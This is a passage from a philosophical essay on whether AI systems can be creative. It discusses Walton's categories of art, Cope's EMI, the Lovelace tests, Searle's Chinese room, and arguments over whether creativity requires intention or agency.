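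Knowing these facts is not enough to perceive the work correctly, and often isn't necessary. In the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduced, *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020), Madeleine Ransom argues that listeners and viewers acquire categories mainly through exposure to many examples, which gradually changes how they perceive new ones. On her account, a novice could in theory learn to hear a style without knowing its history. The correct category for a piece still depends on that history.

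Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*, applies Walton's theory to AICAN, an image generator whose training penalises it for imitating established styles. She argues that its images belong to no established category and have no artist's intention or history of production behind them, so nothing makes any one way of seeing them correct. She concludes that people should treat them as aesthetic objects, which also include natural things that please the eye, rather than as artworks.

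Oddly, her argument implies that a program that imitates Bach does better on one of her tests than a program that works in a new style, simply because the imitation's category already exists. It is also hard to accept that AICAN's images have no history of production, since she counts the methods and conditions of production as part of it. Engineers built the system, trained it and wanted it to depart from known styles, although this is not the kind of history Picasso's painting has.

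### Putting context into the theory

The formalist's best reply to Levinson and Walton is that context can consist of structures too. Mendelssohn's overture was original because of what other people had and had not composed by 1826, and a formal theory can compare one score with earlier scores. Boden's notion of historical creativity already requires such a comparison, and the reward in Schmidhuber's theory depends on everything the agent has heard before. Wit can work similarly, since a joke in a Haydn quartet depends on listeners who expect the music to continue differently because they have heard other quartets.

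Levinson's pairs of works show that a score considered in isolation doesn't settle how original it is, but originality could still depend on musical form alone, as long as the theory covers enough music. Walton's argument is harder to accommodate, because a piece might fit two categories about equally well, and comparing it with other scores might not reveal which one its composer intended.

Comparing scores also leaves out how the maker arrived at the notes. Suppose two people finished identical fugues in the same week, one by working out a new style over several years and the other by copying the first one's draft. Both fugues would differ from earlier music in exactly the same ways, but only the first person achieved anything. The difference lies in how they produced the fugues, and it isn't necessarily a difference of intention, since the copyist had intentions too.

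### The intentional fallacy

*The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946), which Zanzarella cites in support, calls the author's intention "neither available nor desirable" as a standard of literary success. Readers usually can't find out what a poet intended without going outside the poem. Even when they can, a good intention doesn't make a failed poem good. Hanslick had made much the same complaint ninety years earlier, when he wrote that in music no "intention" can make up for "invention". He thought it faint praise to say that a composer "intends something", because it suggests that the composer would like to produce something but can't.

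This is a point about judging a finished work, and Wimsatt and Beardsley separated it from the question of where the work came from. Duelfer (2020), in an essay also called *The Intentional Fallacy*, quotes their remark that one can insist on "the designing intellect as a cause of a poem" without making the design a standard for the critic. Patterson (1990) writes in *Intention* that they granted that a poem does not come into existence by accident.

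If they are right, critics may judge a machine's quartet without asking what anyone meant by it, and may find it excellent. Mackenzie's complaint that Iamus's expression marks seemed "meaningless" would then have to rest on how they sound, not on the fact that no one meant them. But an excellent product may or may not come from a creative process, and the essay assumes a designing intellect and gives no reason to think that a creative process can do without one.

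This argument also can't explain why music should be a special case. Their essay is about literature, and poems plainly have meanings. If we could infer that creativity doesn't need intentionality from the fact that intention is irrelevant to the critic's verdict, we could infer it for poetry too, but Zanzarella says his conclusion doesn't extend beyond music.

Another way to exclude machines is to define music as requiring a human maker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* observes that birdsong contains melodic intervals and heartbeats have rhythm, but that neither counts as music if music requires human agency. Under that requirement, a score by Iamus might not be music either. This seems a poor way to settle the matter, because the requirement is plausible for excluding the wind and the birds, and nobody who proposed it on those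 grounds had to consider something that produces playable parts for a symphony orchestra.

### Cope's artificial Bach

David Cope, an American composer, began work in the early 1980s on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program that writes new pieces in the styles of earlier composers. EMI is a nearly pure case of syntactic manipulation, because its data consist only of scores and include nothing about subjects such as grief or God.

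In its basic form, Cope's program EMI cuts Bach's chorales into short segments, which can be as small as a single beat. With each segment, it stores the note that each voice moves to next. To compose, it takes one segment, looks up those next notes and finds another segment that begins on them, preferably from a different chorale. For example, if a beat leads to a C in the top voice and an A in the bass, any stored beat that begins with that C and A, and with the right notes in the two inner voices, can come next. The join is smooth because Bach had already written a move to those notes. If the only suitable beat is the one that came next in the original, EMI copies it, so the program needs many chorales to produce anything new.

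If EMI assembled a piece only in this way, each step would be correct, but nothing would direct the music towards a climax or an ending. EMI therefore also analyses the function of passages in the original works, such as whether they state, prepare for or extend an idea, or set up and complete a resolution. It then arranges the new segments so that their functions follow a sensible order.

Finally, EMI looks for what Cope calls signatures, short patterns that recur, with small differences, in more than one work by the same composer. Cope regards them as a large part of what makes a style recognisable. EMI keeps signatures more or less whole and puts them in positions similar to those they had in the originals, for instance just before a cadence.

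In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three keyboard pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one was by EMI, and one was by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. When the listeners voted on which was which, they took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

This was a limited test of musical judgment, with one audience and three short pieces, and the listeners might have done better with other examples. It does support a modest formalist claim, that people can't reliably hear in the notes whether a person composed them. Walton thinks an experienced listener can hear that a piece is by Brahms, but he lists "computer-generated Brahmsian music" among the things that might fool her, along with forgeries in the case of paintings. A listener fooled by EMI has heard the style correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about its source.

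In one respect the Oregon audience was nearly right. EMI's piece drew on patterns that Bach had written, whereas Larson had to write his own. Listeners who heard evidence of an intellect in the computer's piece, as Hanslick would have wanted them to, may well have been hearing Bach's.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would write music of real beauty without first living in the world and having feelings of its own. A mazurka that EMI wrote in the style of Chopin made him doubt this. He later wrote that he feared Chopin, music or the human mind might be shallower than he had supposed. He took some comfort from EMI's dependence on composers who had their own styles, since it has none of its own.

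EMI's dependence on other composers' scores matters more than the vote. Zanzarella asks readers to imagine a person and a program that have both absorbed everything Mozart wrote. The program can try more combinations in Mozart's style than the person can, and Zanzarella asks how its pieces would be less original. Perhaps they wouldn't be, but that is because neither the person nor the program would be doing what Mozart did. As Zanzarella points out, Mozart spent years assimilating Bach's counterpoint. He then wrote operas and piano concertos that nobody could assemble from segments of Bach. In Boden's terms, EMI explores a conceptual space that it gets from someone else's scores, and a formalist can say so without mentioning intention or feeling. The contrast with Mozart is therefore a reason to give EMI less credit than the composers it imitates, but not a reason to reject formal theories.

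Cope did not credit EMI as a composer either. According to Zanzarella, he kept all the rights to its music and considered the program incapable of creativity by itself, writing in 1991 that "the hand of the composer is not absent" from what it produces. Cope's role in the process supports this claim. He chose the works that went into the store, decided how similar two patterns had to be to count as a signature, and selected the results he thought worth hearing. His claim therefore doesn't need an implicit theory that ties creativity to an author's experience and will, though Zanzarella thinks verdicts like this depend on one. For the Oregon piece, Bach supplied the material and Cope supplied the method and the final choice, so EMI mainly added the order of the segments.

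## Origination and understanding in systems that follow rules

Perhaps EMI deserves so little credit for its Bach pieces only because Cope's method relies so heavily on Bach. If so, another program could deserve more. Two older objections, that a program originates nothing and that it understands nothing, imply that no program could. Both apply to any system that only operates on structures, however good its output.

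### Lovelace's notes

The objection about origination comes from *Notes by the Translator*, which Ada Lovelace attached to her 1843 English translation of an article by Luigi Menabrea. The article described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In her last note, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and can do "whatever we *know how to order it* to perform". She wrote that its job was to help people use what they already knew.

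Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, take Lovelace to mean that a program can yield only what is already in its memory or its code. Her other notes suggest that she was making a weaker claim. She pointed out that the Analytical Engine could solve a formula nobody had worked through, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She hoped it would settle calculations that people kept getting wrong, such as those for the moon's motion, where the astronomers' figures agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. The correct figures would have been new to everyone. She also thought the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on.

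Lovelace believed that a machine might compose and still originate nothing. Her position is consistent if originating a piece means devising the method that produces it, and the machine only carries out that method. She was also trying to correct exaggerated hopes for one particular machine, and she warned that people who overrate a new invention at first tend to underrate it later.

### Turing's reply

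Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but he thought it might have had the ability. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including any that could originate things.

He also considered two variants of the objection. The first was that machines never do anything really new. He replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed a teacher planted, or from following well-known principles. The second was that machines never take people by surprise. He replied that they often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

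Surprise is a poor test of origination, though, because it depends on how much the observer knows. Turing himself had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. It could have kept surprising people indefinitely, but nobody would call it creative. His remark about the planted seed is more effective. Everyone owes their abilities partly to other people, so a critic can't dismiss a machine's work just because the machine does too.

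### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, were unimpressed by Turing's answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because computers do unintended things only when people are careless or not clever enough, or when the hardware fails. They proposed a test of origination, which Riedl (2014) restates in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*. An agent *a*, designed by a person *h*, passes if and only if

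- *a* produces an output *o*;
- *a* did so by processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error; and
- *h*, or someone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

The requirement of repeatable processes is meant to exclude accidents. In *The Lovelace Test Responds*, the blogger tra38 (2015) quotes the original paper's example of a car-factory robot that mistakenly fixes a spare tyre to a bumper, which gives some designers the idea for a new kind of car. According to the paper, the robot did not originate the car. tra38 asks who did, since neither the designers nor the programmers thought of putting the tyre there. Probably the tyre's position was an accident and the designers had the idea, because they saw what the position was good for.

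*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, calls the test "rather abstract". A large part of the problem is that "explain" could mean giving a general explanation or a detailed one. The developers of an image generator can explain in general how it makes pictures, since they designed the training procedure and can repeat every calculation. They usually can't explain, in terms a person could follow, why it put a particular cloud where it did. If a general explanation is enough to make a system fail, no program can pass. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone with the resources to build a system could, given time, explain its output, and that even with a learning system one can deduce the data behind it. If the explanation has to be detailed, many networks pass, including some whose output is worthless, because none of the three conditions requires *o* to be any good.

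Bringsjord discussed opaque networks in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He expected developers to say that their systems meet his condition about explanation because they are black boxes. He answered that the tasks are too simple to count. He did not accept AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, as a contender, because people can define perfect play in Go and a fast enough machine could find it by search. A good novel with no prestored passages would impress him. However, the test as stated doesn't mention how hard the task is, so this is a new requirement. It also seems wrong for people, because perfect play in Go is just as definable for human masters, and nobody concludes that they have never had a creative idea.

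The test also makes creativity depend on what the designer knows. Suppose a program writes a fine string quartet and its designer needs ten years to work out how. Once she understands the process, the program no longer passes, although the process hasn't changed. If neuroscientists explained in detail how Beethoven wrote his quartets, he would still have originated them.

Riedl's version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and sets any requirements that a person could put into words, and a referee checks that an average person could meet them. For example, the evaluator might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The story can be dull as long as it meets the requirements, and the evaluator can keep adding more until the system fails. No story generator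 could pass in 2014. By late 2023, the language model GPT-4 could produce three rhyming stanzas when Langland-Hassan asked it for a poem of about twelve lines on whether AI is creative. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes success on Lovelace 2.0 as compelling evidence of intelligence. It may be, but Lovelace's name is an odd choice for a test that measures how well a machine does what people order it to do.

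### When nobody wrote the rules

Lovelace was writing about a machine whose operations somebody had to specify on punched cards. Engineers specify how a trained network learns, but not how it should draw a goat. Langland-Hassan describes a common method that pairs an image generator with a detector, a second network that classifies pictures of goats as real or generated. When the detector correctly identifies a generated picture, the training procedure adjusts the connections in the generator that contributed most to the detection. When the detector classifies a generated picture as real, the procedure adjusts the detector. Eventually the generator produces convincing pictures of goats by a rule that nobody gave it and that nobody may ever know.

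Turing had already seen that learning machines posed a problem for Lovelace's wording, because their teachers would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also anticipated Boden's point that some rules can change while the rules for changing them stay fixed.

People order the machine to learn and it does so, as a defender of Lovelace can still point out, but this no longer implies that they know how to order the result. Similarly, parents who send their daughter to piano lessons haven't composed the pieces she writes later.

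### Whose novelty is it?

What is new in a system's output may have come from the people who built the system, the person who typed the request, or the works in the training data, even if nobody had that output in mind.

How much the builders contribute varies a great deal. In *Creativity and the Machine*, Fossa discusses The Next Rembrandt, software that produced a new portrait in Rembrandt's style. The team assembled a database of Rembrandt's paintings, used it to choose a suitable subject, and had the software combine features typical of his work. Fossa warns that using the word "create" for both a painter and a program that imitates him does not show that they do the same thing. He recommends thinking of such machines as mediums of human artistic experience. That description suits The Next Rembrandt, because people made many of the choices that a portrait painter would make.

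It fits AlphaGo less well. Its builders gave it the aim of winning, but they could not have beaten Lee Sedol themselves, and some of its strategies were new to experts. Langland-Hassan cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players' moves improved and became more varied after Go programs like AlphaGo appeared. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but if those records had already contained everything it did, human players would have had little to learn from it.

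The person who writes the prompt also has a claim. Cross's *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* begins with Jason Allen, who won first place in an amateur digital arts competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he made using Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. Legal ownership is a separate matter, but a prompter's claim to what is new in a picture presumably gets stronger the more he specifies and the more versions he rejects. At the other extreme, Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to suggest a good prompt about creativity, imagination and AI, and gave the suggestion to Midjourney. He contributed a topic, like a patron who commissions an altarpiece about St Francis, and few people would credit the patron with painting the altarpiece.

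The case for crediting the training data is harder to dismiss, because the model could do nothing without it. In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry jpeg" of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, so the picture on screen is an approximation. Chiang thinks language models treat text similarly and look intelligent because they copy it inexactly, whereas exact copying would look like rote memorisation. He adds that starting with a blurry copy of unoriginal work "isn't a good way to create original work".

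Langland-Hassan replies that GPT-4 has no saved text to cut and paste, only statistical relationships between words. But a JPEG has no list of pixels either, only numbers from which software can rebuild them, and it still stores the picture. If a language model can recite a famous speech word for word, its statistics store the speech in the only sense that matters for copying. How much a network copies also depends on its design, as Levine and Weiss found with their face generators. The patchwork images that Kamb and Ganguli studied fall between copies and new pictures. Whether generative models copy probably has no general answer, because it can differ between networks and even between outputs of the same network.

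Langland-Hassan's better argument is that GPT-4 could deal with problems that were not in its training data. When Microsoft researchers described scenes in which people behaved irrationally, it suggested plausible reasons for the behavior, such as why an employee might avoid a task and later brag about not having done it. The model may still be compressing its data, though. Newton's law of gravity, Schmidhuber's example of compression, also predicts the fall of apples that nobody has observed. Chiang's comparison with a blurry photograph is misleading because a photograph of a street can't show what is round the corner, while the right kind of compression can yield things that were never in the original.

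Chiang may still be right about much AI art. Langland-Hassan concedes that many AI creations are "blandly derivative", and he suspects that a model trained on nearly every image online lacks a distinctive voice. A model trained on a small, carefully chosen collection might have a more distinctive one, though whoever chose the collection would get some of the credit.

### The Chinese room

The second objection is that a program could produce something that nobody had put into it and still not understand what it had produced. The best-known version is the Chinese room argument, which John Searle published in 1980. According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, it was also part of the reason for proposing the original Lovelace test.

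Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He finds the matching shapes in the book, follows its instructions and pushes other shapes back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the conversation. A computer running a program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concluded that syntax alone doesn't provide semantics and that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

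A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain a second system that does. Others propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols. Others imagine a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that it would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. These exchanges rarely change anyone's mind, because functionalists think that understanding consists in what a system can do, and Searle disagrees.

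Training affects Searle's argument far less than Lovelace's, because his doesn't depend on who wrote the rules, or whether anyone did. To run a neural network by hand, he would multiply and add enormous quantities of numbers instead of looking up symbols by their shapes, and he would understand just as little.

### What a creator has to understand

Searle's argument applies to music too, although Zanzarella exempts it. Imagine that the man in the room has never heard a note and has rules for harmonising chorales. He sends out correct harmonies without knowing that the marks stand for sounds, or that a dominant chord makes listeners expect the home key. If the man in Searle's original room understands no Chinese, this man understands no harmony, even in Zanzarella's limited sense of knowing what each chord does.

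A defender of machine composers can instead deny that creating requires understanding. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, argues that AI systems can have "flair" if flair requires only skill. The term comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who holds that creativity requires flair as well as novelty and value. *AI Creativity*, a post on the blog computationalphilosopher, explains that Gaut defines flair by the cases it excludes, such as spilling paint that happens to make a gorgeous design, searching mechanically through the options, and following rules. Requiring skill certainly excludes the spilt paint, since a skilled process gets good results reliably, but it may not exclude mechanical search, which can also be very reliable.

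When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain its choices in a poem it had written, its answer gave the rhyme scheme as ABAB, but the poem rhymes AABB. This is an odd gap between skill and understanding. Artists often can't say where an idea came from, and nobody thinks less of them for it, but a poet who couldn't tell that she had written couplets would be much stranger. The lines do rhyme, so GPT-4 had some command of rhyme even though its description was wrong. This was only one poem by one model.

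How much a creator has to understand probably depends on what she makes. A Go player needs to know how a move changes a position, and a program that reliably judges which side is winning has much of that knowledge, at least on a functionalist view. Fiction requires more. In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord praises Flannery O'Connor for making readers feel what a character feels in a few sentences. Riedl thinks a storyteller needs common sense, the ability to plan and an understanding of other people's minds.

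### Modelling an agent and being one

In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) focuses on agency rather than understanding. She describes a "Standard Objection" to creative computers, which rests on the fact that they strictly follow rules. She denies that following rules is enough to prevent creativity, because some human art is both rule-bound and creative. In an earlier version of the argument, *Rule-Bound Creativity in AI Art* (London Aesthetics Forum, 2024), she points to people who contribute creatively while carrying out another artist's instructions. For example, one set of instructions for Sol LeWitt's wall drawings calls for vertical lines that are not straight and do not touch, so whoever draws them has to decide how each line bends.

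Thomson-Jones also grants that generative models produce genuinely new things and can appear to be agents. But she argues that rule-bound production is creative only in a way that requires agency. The rules of a generative model are rules for modelling certain functions of agency, and in her view they cannot be rules for making the system an actual agent.

Like the instructions for the wall drawing, a generative model's instructions leave something open, since one prompt can lead to many different images. A diffusion model even adjusts each patch of an image to suit the patches around it, much as a person drawing on the wall might bend a line away from its neighbour. The difference, if there is one, is that the person has an aim, such as covering the wall evenly, and the model does not.

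The Chinese room can't establish Thomson-Jones's conclusion about agency as easily as Searle's conclusion about understanding, because the man in the room is an agent. He decides to follow the rulebook and could stop. But he has no purposes to do with the conversation, because he is trying to match shapes and doesn't know that he is answering a question about the weather. Someone could also reject Searle's conclusion and accept hers, by holding that the whole room understands Chinese but denying that it is trying to tell anybody anything.

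In 2024 Thomson-Jones said that whether these rules could instantiate agency depended partly on the limits of generative machine learning. Her later claim that they *cannot* brings her closer to Searle. But a model is sometimes an instance of what it models, as when a program that models addition also adds. If being an agent consists in pursuing goals, choosing means and correcting mistakes, then a program that did all of this would be an agent, even if its makers had intended only to model one. Present systems model only certain functions of agency, which is a good reason to deny that they are agents, but it doesn't show that no set of rules could produce one. To show that, she would need to establish that agency is more than a matter of functions, and functionalists will resist this for the same reason that they resist Searle.

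## Intention and agency

Whether a program could be an agent matters only if creativity requires an agent. Thomson-Jones and several other philosophers think it does, though the psychologists who use the standard definition generally don't mention agency. The philosophers' two main arguments both start from things that are new and valuable but that people hesitate to call creative.

### The intentional agency condition

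The simple version of the intentional agency condition, that nothing is creative unless an agent produced it by acting on purpose, is too loose. The snowboarder was acting on purpose, because she meant to get down the mountain, but her purpose had nothing to do with the pattern her tracks made. A more exact version is that a product is creative only if

- an agent produced it;
- the agent was acting on purpose; and
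- the features that make the product new and valuable come from that purposeful activity and not from luck.

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, make roughly this demand when they require a creative product to be the non-accidental result of agency. (The same two philosophers wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity.)

Creativity cannot require the agent to intend every detail of the product. As the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner points out, someone who foresaw the whole result at the start would need no further process to come up with it. A less detailed intention must be enough, such as a composer's intention to write a slow movement that uses an earlier theme.

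Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue against the intention condition in their preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*. They take it to require goals that the agent consciously represents and desires. Whether acting on purpose requires consciousness is a separate question, and the condition is easier to assess if that question is set aside.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a song about leaving home. The system drafts forty songs and delivers one, explaining that it chose this one because the last verse repeats the first line, which by then means something different. Neither the person who asked nor the system's engineers had a particular song in mind. If the song is good, was the system creative?

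### The argument from accident

Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints while walking through a studio. They spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. With some natural examples added, the argument runs:

1. The person who spilled the paint was not creative.
2. Snowflakes and sunsets can be new and beautiful, but they are not creative either.
3. The best explanation of both verdicts is that no agent produced these things on purpose.
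4. Therefore nothing is creative unless an agent produced it on purpose.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Luck explains why the spill isn't creative, but it doesn't explain all of Gaut's natural cases. One of them is an oyster, which makes a pearl by a regular biological process. A defender of the condition will say that neither case is creative because both lack a purpose. A critic can say that the spill isn't creative because it was a fluke, and that the oyster isn't because it can only make one sort of thing.

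Paul and Stokes also appeal to how people talk. They think that saying "That sunset is creative" would seem like nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who believes God made the sunset can sensibly call it creative, which suggests that the word becomes appropriate as soon as there is an agent. This is a clever comparison because the sunset is the same in both cases. But God is supposed to have understanding and skill as well as purposes, so the comparison doesn't show which of these makes the difference.

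In their most ambitious argument, Paul and Stokes describe two imaginary worlds. In one, beautiful and useful objects appear when people need them. In the other, the inhabitants produce such objects by instinct, as easily as people breathe. Paul and Stokes believe that neither world contains creativity, and they conclude that creativity's need for agency is not just a fact about how people happen to talk.

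The second world is more relevant to trained networks because it has a productive process but no intentions. However, its inhabitants have the best solutions wired in, so they may lack creativity because they have nothing left to discover. If one of them instinctively made a kind of tool that nobody's instincts had produced before, it would be less obvious that this inhabitant lacked creativity. Paul and Stokes admit that the details of such worlds are hard to fill in, and they don't consider any of their arguments conclusive on its own.

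The song about leaving home is quite different from the spilled paint because the system, if asked for another song, would probably produce another competent one, whereas nobody expects a second spill to produce a second masterpiece. The argument therefore excludes the song only if the third premise is right and the lack of a purpose matters rather than luck.

### The argument from praise

The second argument tries to explain why a purpose matters:

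1. To call something creative is to praise someone for it.
2. It is appropriate to praise people only for what they are responsible for.
3. People are responsible only for what they do intentionally.
4. Therefore it is appropriate to call something creative only if someone produced it intentionally.

Paul and Stokes think that only someone who misunderstood the word "creative" would say "Guernica is creative, but no one is responsible for it". By contrast, someone could call a valley beautiful and add that no one is responsible for it without sounding odd.

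The third premise is too strong. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is responsible for the accident, although she didn't intend it, because she could have paid attention. Defenders could instead say that people are responsible for what results from their activity as agents. A songwriter could then take credit for a line she never planned, since it came to her while she was deliberately working on a song. This weaker premise still requires an agent, but she need not have intended the specific thing that people admire.

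Natural gifts are a problem for the second premise. People compliment a singer on her perfect pitch, which she may have done nothing to acquire. A defender of the premise might reply that this is admiration and not praise, because it doesn't give her credit for anything. That distinction seems fair, but the defender then has to show that "creative" expresses praise and not just admiration.

Pearson and colleagues use a similar distinction. They think that "creative" always expresses approval, apart from awkward cases such as creative torture. This approval is usually praise when the word applies to people, but someone who calls a generative model creative approves only of its ability to make new and valuable things, without implying that the model deserves anything. Someone could therefore call the song system creative to compliment its abilities without holding it responsible for the song.

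Even if all the premises are true, they lead to a conclusion about when it is appropriate to *call* something creative. A defender must also claim that whatever people can't appropriately call creative isn't creative. Paul and Stokes recognise that this is a large step and say they draw no strong metaphysical conclusion from their test sentences.

### Flair

Acting on purpose is only one part of the flair that Gaut requires of a creator. Helliwell finds four components in his account, each of which excludes a particular case:

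| What flair requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Spilling paint by accident |
| Understanding or skill | Mixing rubber with one material after another, as Charles Goodyear did before he discovered vulcanisation |
| Judgment about how to apply any rules | Painting by numbers |
| Ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee that keeps adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away |

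Some of these exclusions are doubtful. Helliwell points out that Goodyear made his discovery when he accidentally dropped a mixture on a hot surface, so luck may be a better reason than mechanical search for excluding him. She also cites reports of chimpanzees that refuse to continue once a painting is finished. If the reports are right, some chimpanzees can evaluate their work.

Flair is compatible with some luck, because Gaut counts serendipity as the skilful use of chance. If the person who spilled the paint had looked at the canvas, seen what was good about it and decided to leave it alone, the picture would partly have been her doing. In the chimpanzee's case, the trainer makes that decision. Choosing what to keep can therefore contribute to creativity even when the material is accidental, which matters for a system that chooses one song out of forty.

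Helliwell thinks AI systems can have all four components if skill replaces understanding as one of them. For evaluation, she relies on the detectors that help to train some image generators. A detector evaluates pictures during training, but engineers normally set it aside afterwards, so nothing in the finished generator checks what it draws. The song system is a better example, because it compares its drafts before it delivers one.

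Helliwell thinks an agent needs intentional mental states, such as beliefs and desires, but that AI can act "purposively", directing its activity at a goal, without having any. On her view, then, AI could have flair without being an agent. Paul and Stokes, who describe flair as shorthand for several features of agency, would presumably object that she has kept the features but removed the agency that unified them. She answers that the remaining features still exclude the uncreative cases, and that Gaut's stated reason for requiring flair was to exclude them.

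### Creativity in nature

Currie and Turner (2023) go further in *Creativity Without Agency* and deny that creativity requires even a goal. Their main example is the ceratopsids, horned dinosaurs such as Triceratops, in which evolution produced a remarkable variety of horns and frills on the same basic skull. They compare this with the invention of Velcro. Georges de Mestral, a Swiss engineer, became curious in 1941 about the burrs that stuck to his trousers. He spent about eight years on a synthetic version and switched from cotton to nylon when the cotton wore out too quickly.

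Unlike de Mestral, evolution had no purpose, but Currie and Turner argue that it has a flair of its own. It combines, explores and transforms, as in Boden's account; it is sensitive to context, since selection favours whatever suits the environment; it is spontaneous, in that its results are hard to predict; and its results prompt people to investigate how they came about. People can't sensibly praise evolution, but they can be surprised and awed by what it produces, and Currie and Turner think that little of value is lost if creativity doesn't always deserve praise. People are creative by means of agency, but on their view agency is no more part of what creativity is than a bird's flapping is part of what flight is.

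This is a good answer to the argument from accident. Selection is not random, even if mutations may be, and nothing in the paint spill corresponds to it. Currie and Turner can therefore exclude the spill without mentioning intention. Their fourth feature seems less useful because it is a fact about observers. Snowflakes have prompted investigation too, although the weather that produces them is not creative.

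Defenders of the condition can reply that "selection" means different things in the two cases. De Mestral rejected cotton because it didn't do what he wanted. Nothing in evolution preferred one frill to another, except perhaps the animals' mates; some animals left more offspring than others. Currie and Turner accept that one could recognise two kinds of creativity, one with agency and one without. They prefer a single concept because it makes sense of the similarities, but they call this partly a matter of taste. If so, the example of evolution doesn't refute the intentional agency condition as an account of composers' and engineers' creativity.

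Currie and Turner also offer a second theory, on which a process is creative if its product deserves the kind of attention people give things when judging them aesthetically. This has the awkward consequence that spilling the paint could count as creative, since the canvas might well deserve that attention. They suggest that their notion of flair can help determine which kinds of attention are relevant, but then the theory no longer depends on the product alone.

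If creativity depends on evolutionary flair, the system's forty drafts and its method of choosing among them are a large part of the case for calling it creative. The system works much like a songwriter Currie and Turner mention, who jots down hundreds of haphazard lyrics and uses only a few. If creativity depends only on the product, as the other theory holds, the thirty-nine rejected songs are irrelevant, and the system would have been just as creative if it had produced the good one first.

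### Tuning

Langland-Hassan argues that an unintended result need not be accidental. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even if the player wasn't thinking about harmony. Training similarly tunes a neural network, so its good outputs are not flukes, even if they are unintended. Langland-Hassan thinks genes and experience have similarly tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Young says he stops writing as soon as he notices himself trying to think, and starts again when an idea comes from nowhere.

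Young's habits are weaker evidence against the condition than they seem. He sits down to write, stops when thinking gets in the way and resumes when an idea arrives. He does all this deliberately, to get songs, and the condition never required him to intend each line. Langland-Hassan doubts that agency explains why people give Young more credit than the snowboarder, because people don't usually think about how much effort a work took. But effort is not the same as purpose, since a song written in ten minutes can be as deliberate as one that took a year.

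Tuning also seems too broad a criterion for creativity. Wind chimes are tuned so that any sequence of notes will sound pleasant. In a breeze, they may produce a melody that nobody has heard before, and it is no accident that it sounds good, though no one intended that melody. Yet hardly anyone would call the chimes creative. Langland-Hassan could correctly reply that a network's tuning is vastly more complex, but he would need to explain why that complexity matters for creativity.

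Pearson and colleagues like the idea of tuning but find it underdeveloped. They object that a single success doesn't show that a system is tuned, because it might have been a fluke. Langland-Hassan can accept this point about evidence, since a guitar strummed only once may still be in tune even if the listener can't be sure. Their more serious objection is that a machine could express its tuning perfectly by producing almost the same picture over and over, and nobody would call it creative for that.

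### Creative ability

Pearson and colleagues therefore propose that to call something creative is to credit it with an ability. Whatever has this ability must be organised so that it has produced at least one new and valuable thing and could produce others without relying on pure chance. The ability must also be the main cause of what was produced. A monkey at a typewriter that occasionally produces a good poem would not count as creative.

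On this account, intention is evidence of creative ability. A snooker player who names the pocket before she plays the shot gives better evidence of skill than one who just pots the ball, because her success is harder to put down to luck. Being able to explain the shot afterwards is further evidence. Pearson and colleagues list other signs, such as repeated success, a design meant to produce new and valuable things, adapting to obstacles, and results that are neither wholly predictable nor wholly random. None of these signs is necessary, and a black box that kept producing masterpieces would count as creative even if it gave no information about its intentions.

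Emily Brontë's case is compatible with this view, even though *Wuthering Heights* was her only novel. The book required countless smaller inventions, and there is evidence that she planned it carefully. Pearson and colleagues infer that she could almost certainly have written another good book if she had lived longer. The same reasoning applies to the song. Drafting and rejecting are parts of the system's method, so one good song out of forty drafts need not count as a poor success rate. A better test is whether the system can do equally well with later requests without writing much the same song each time.

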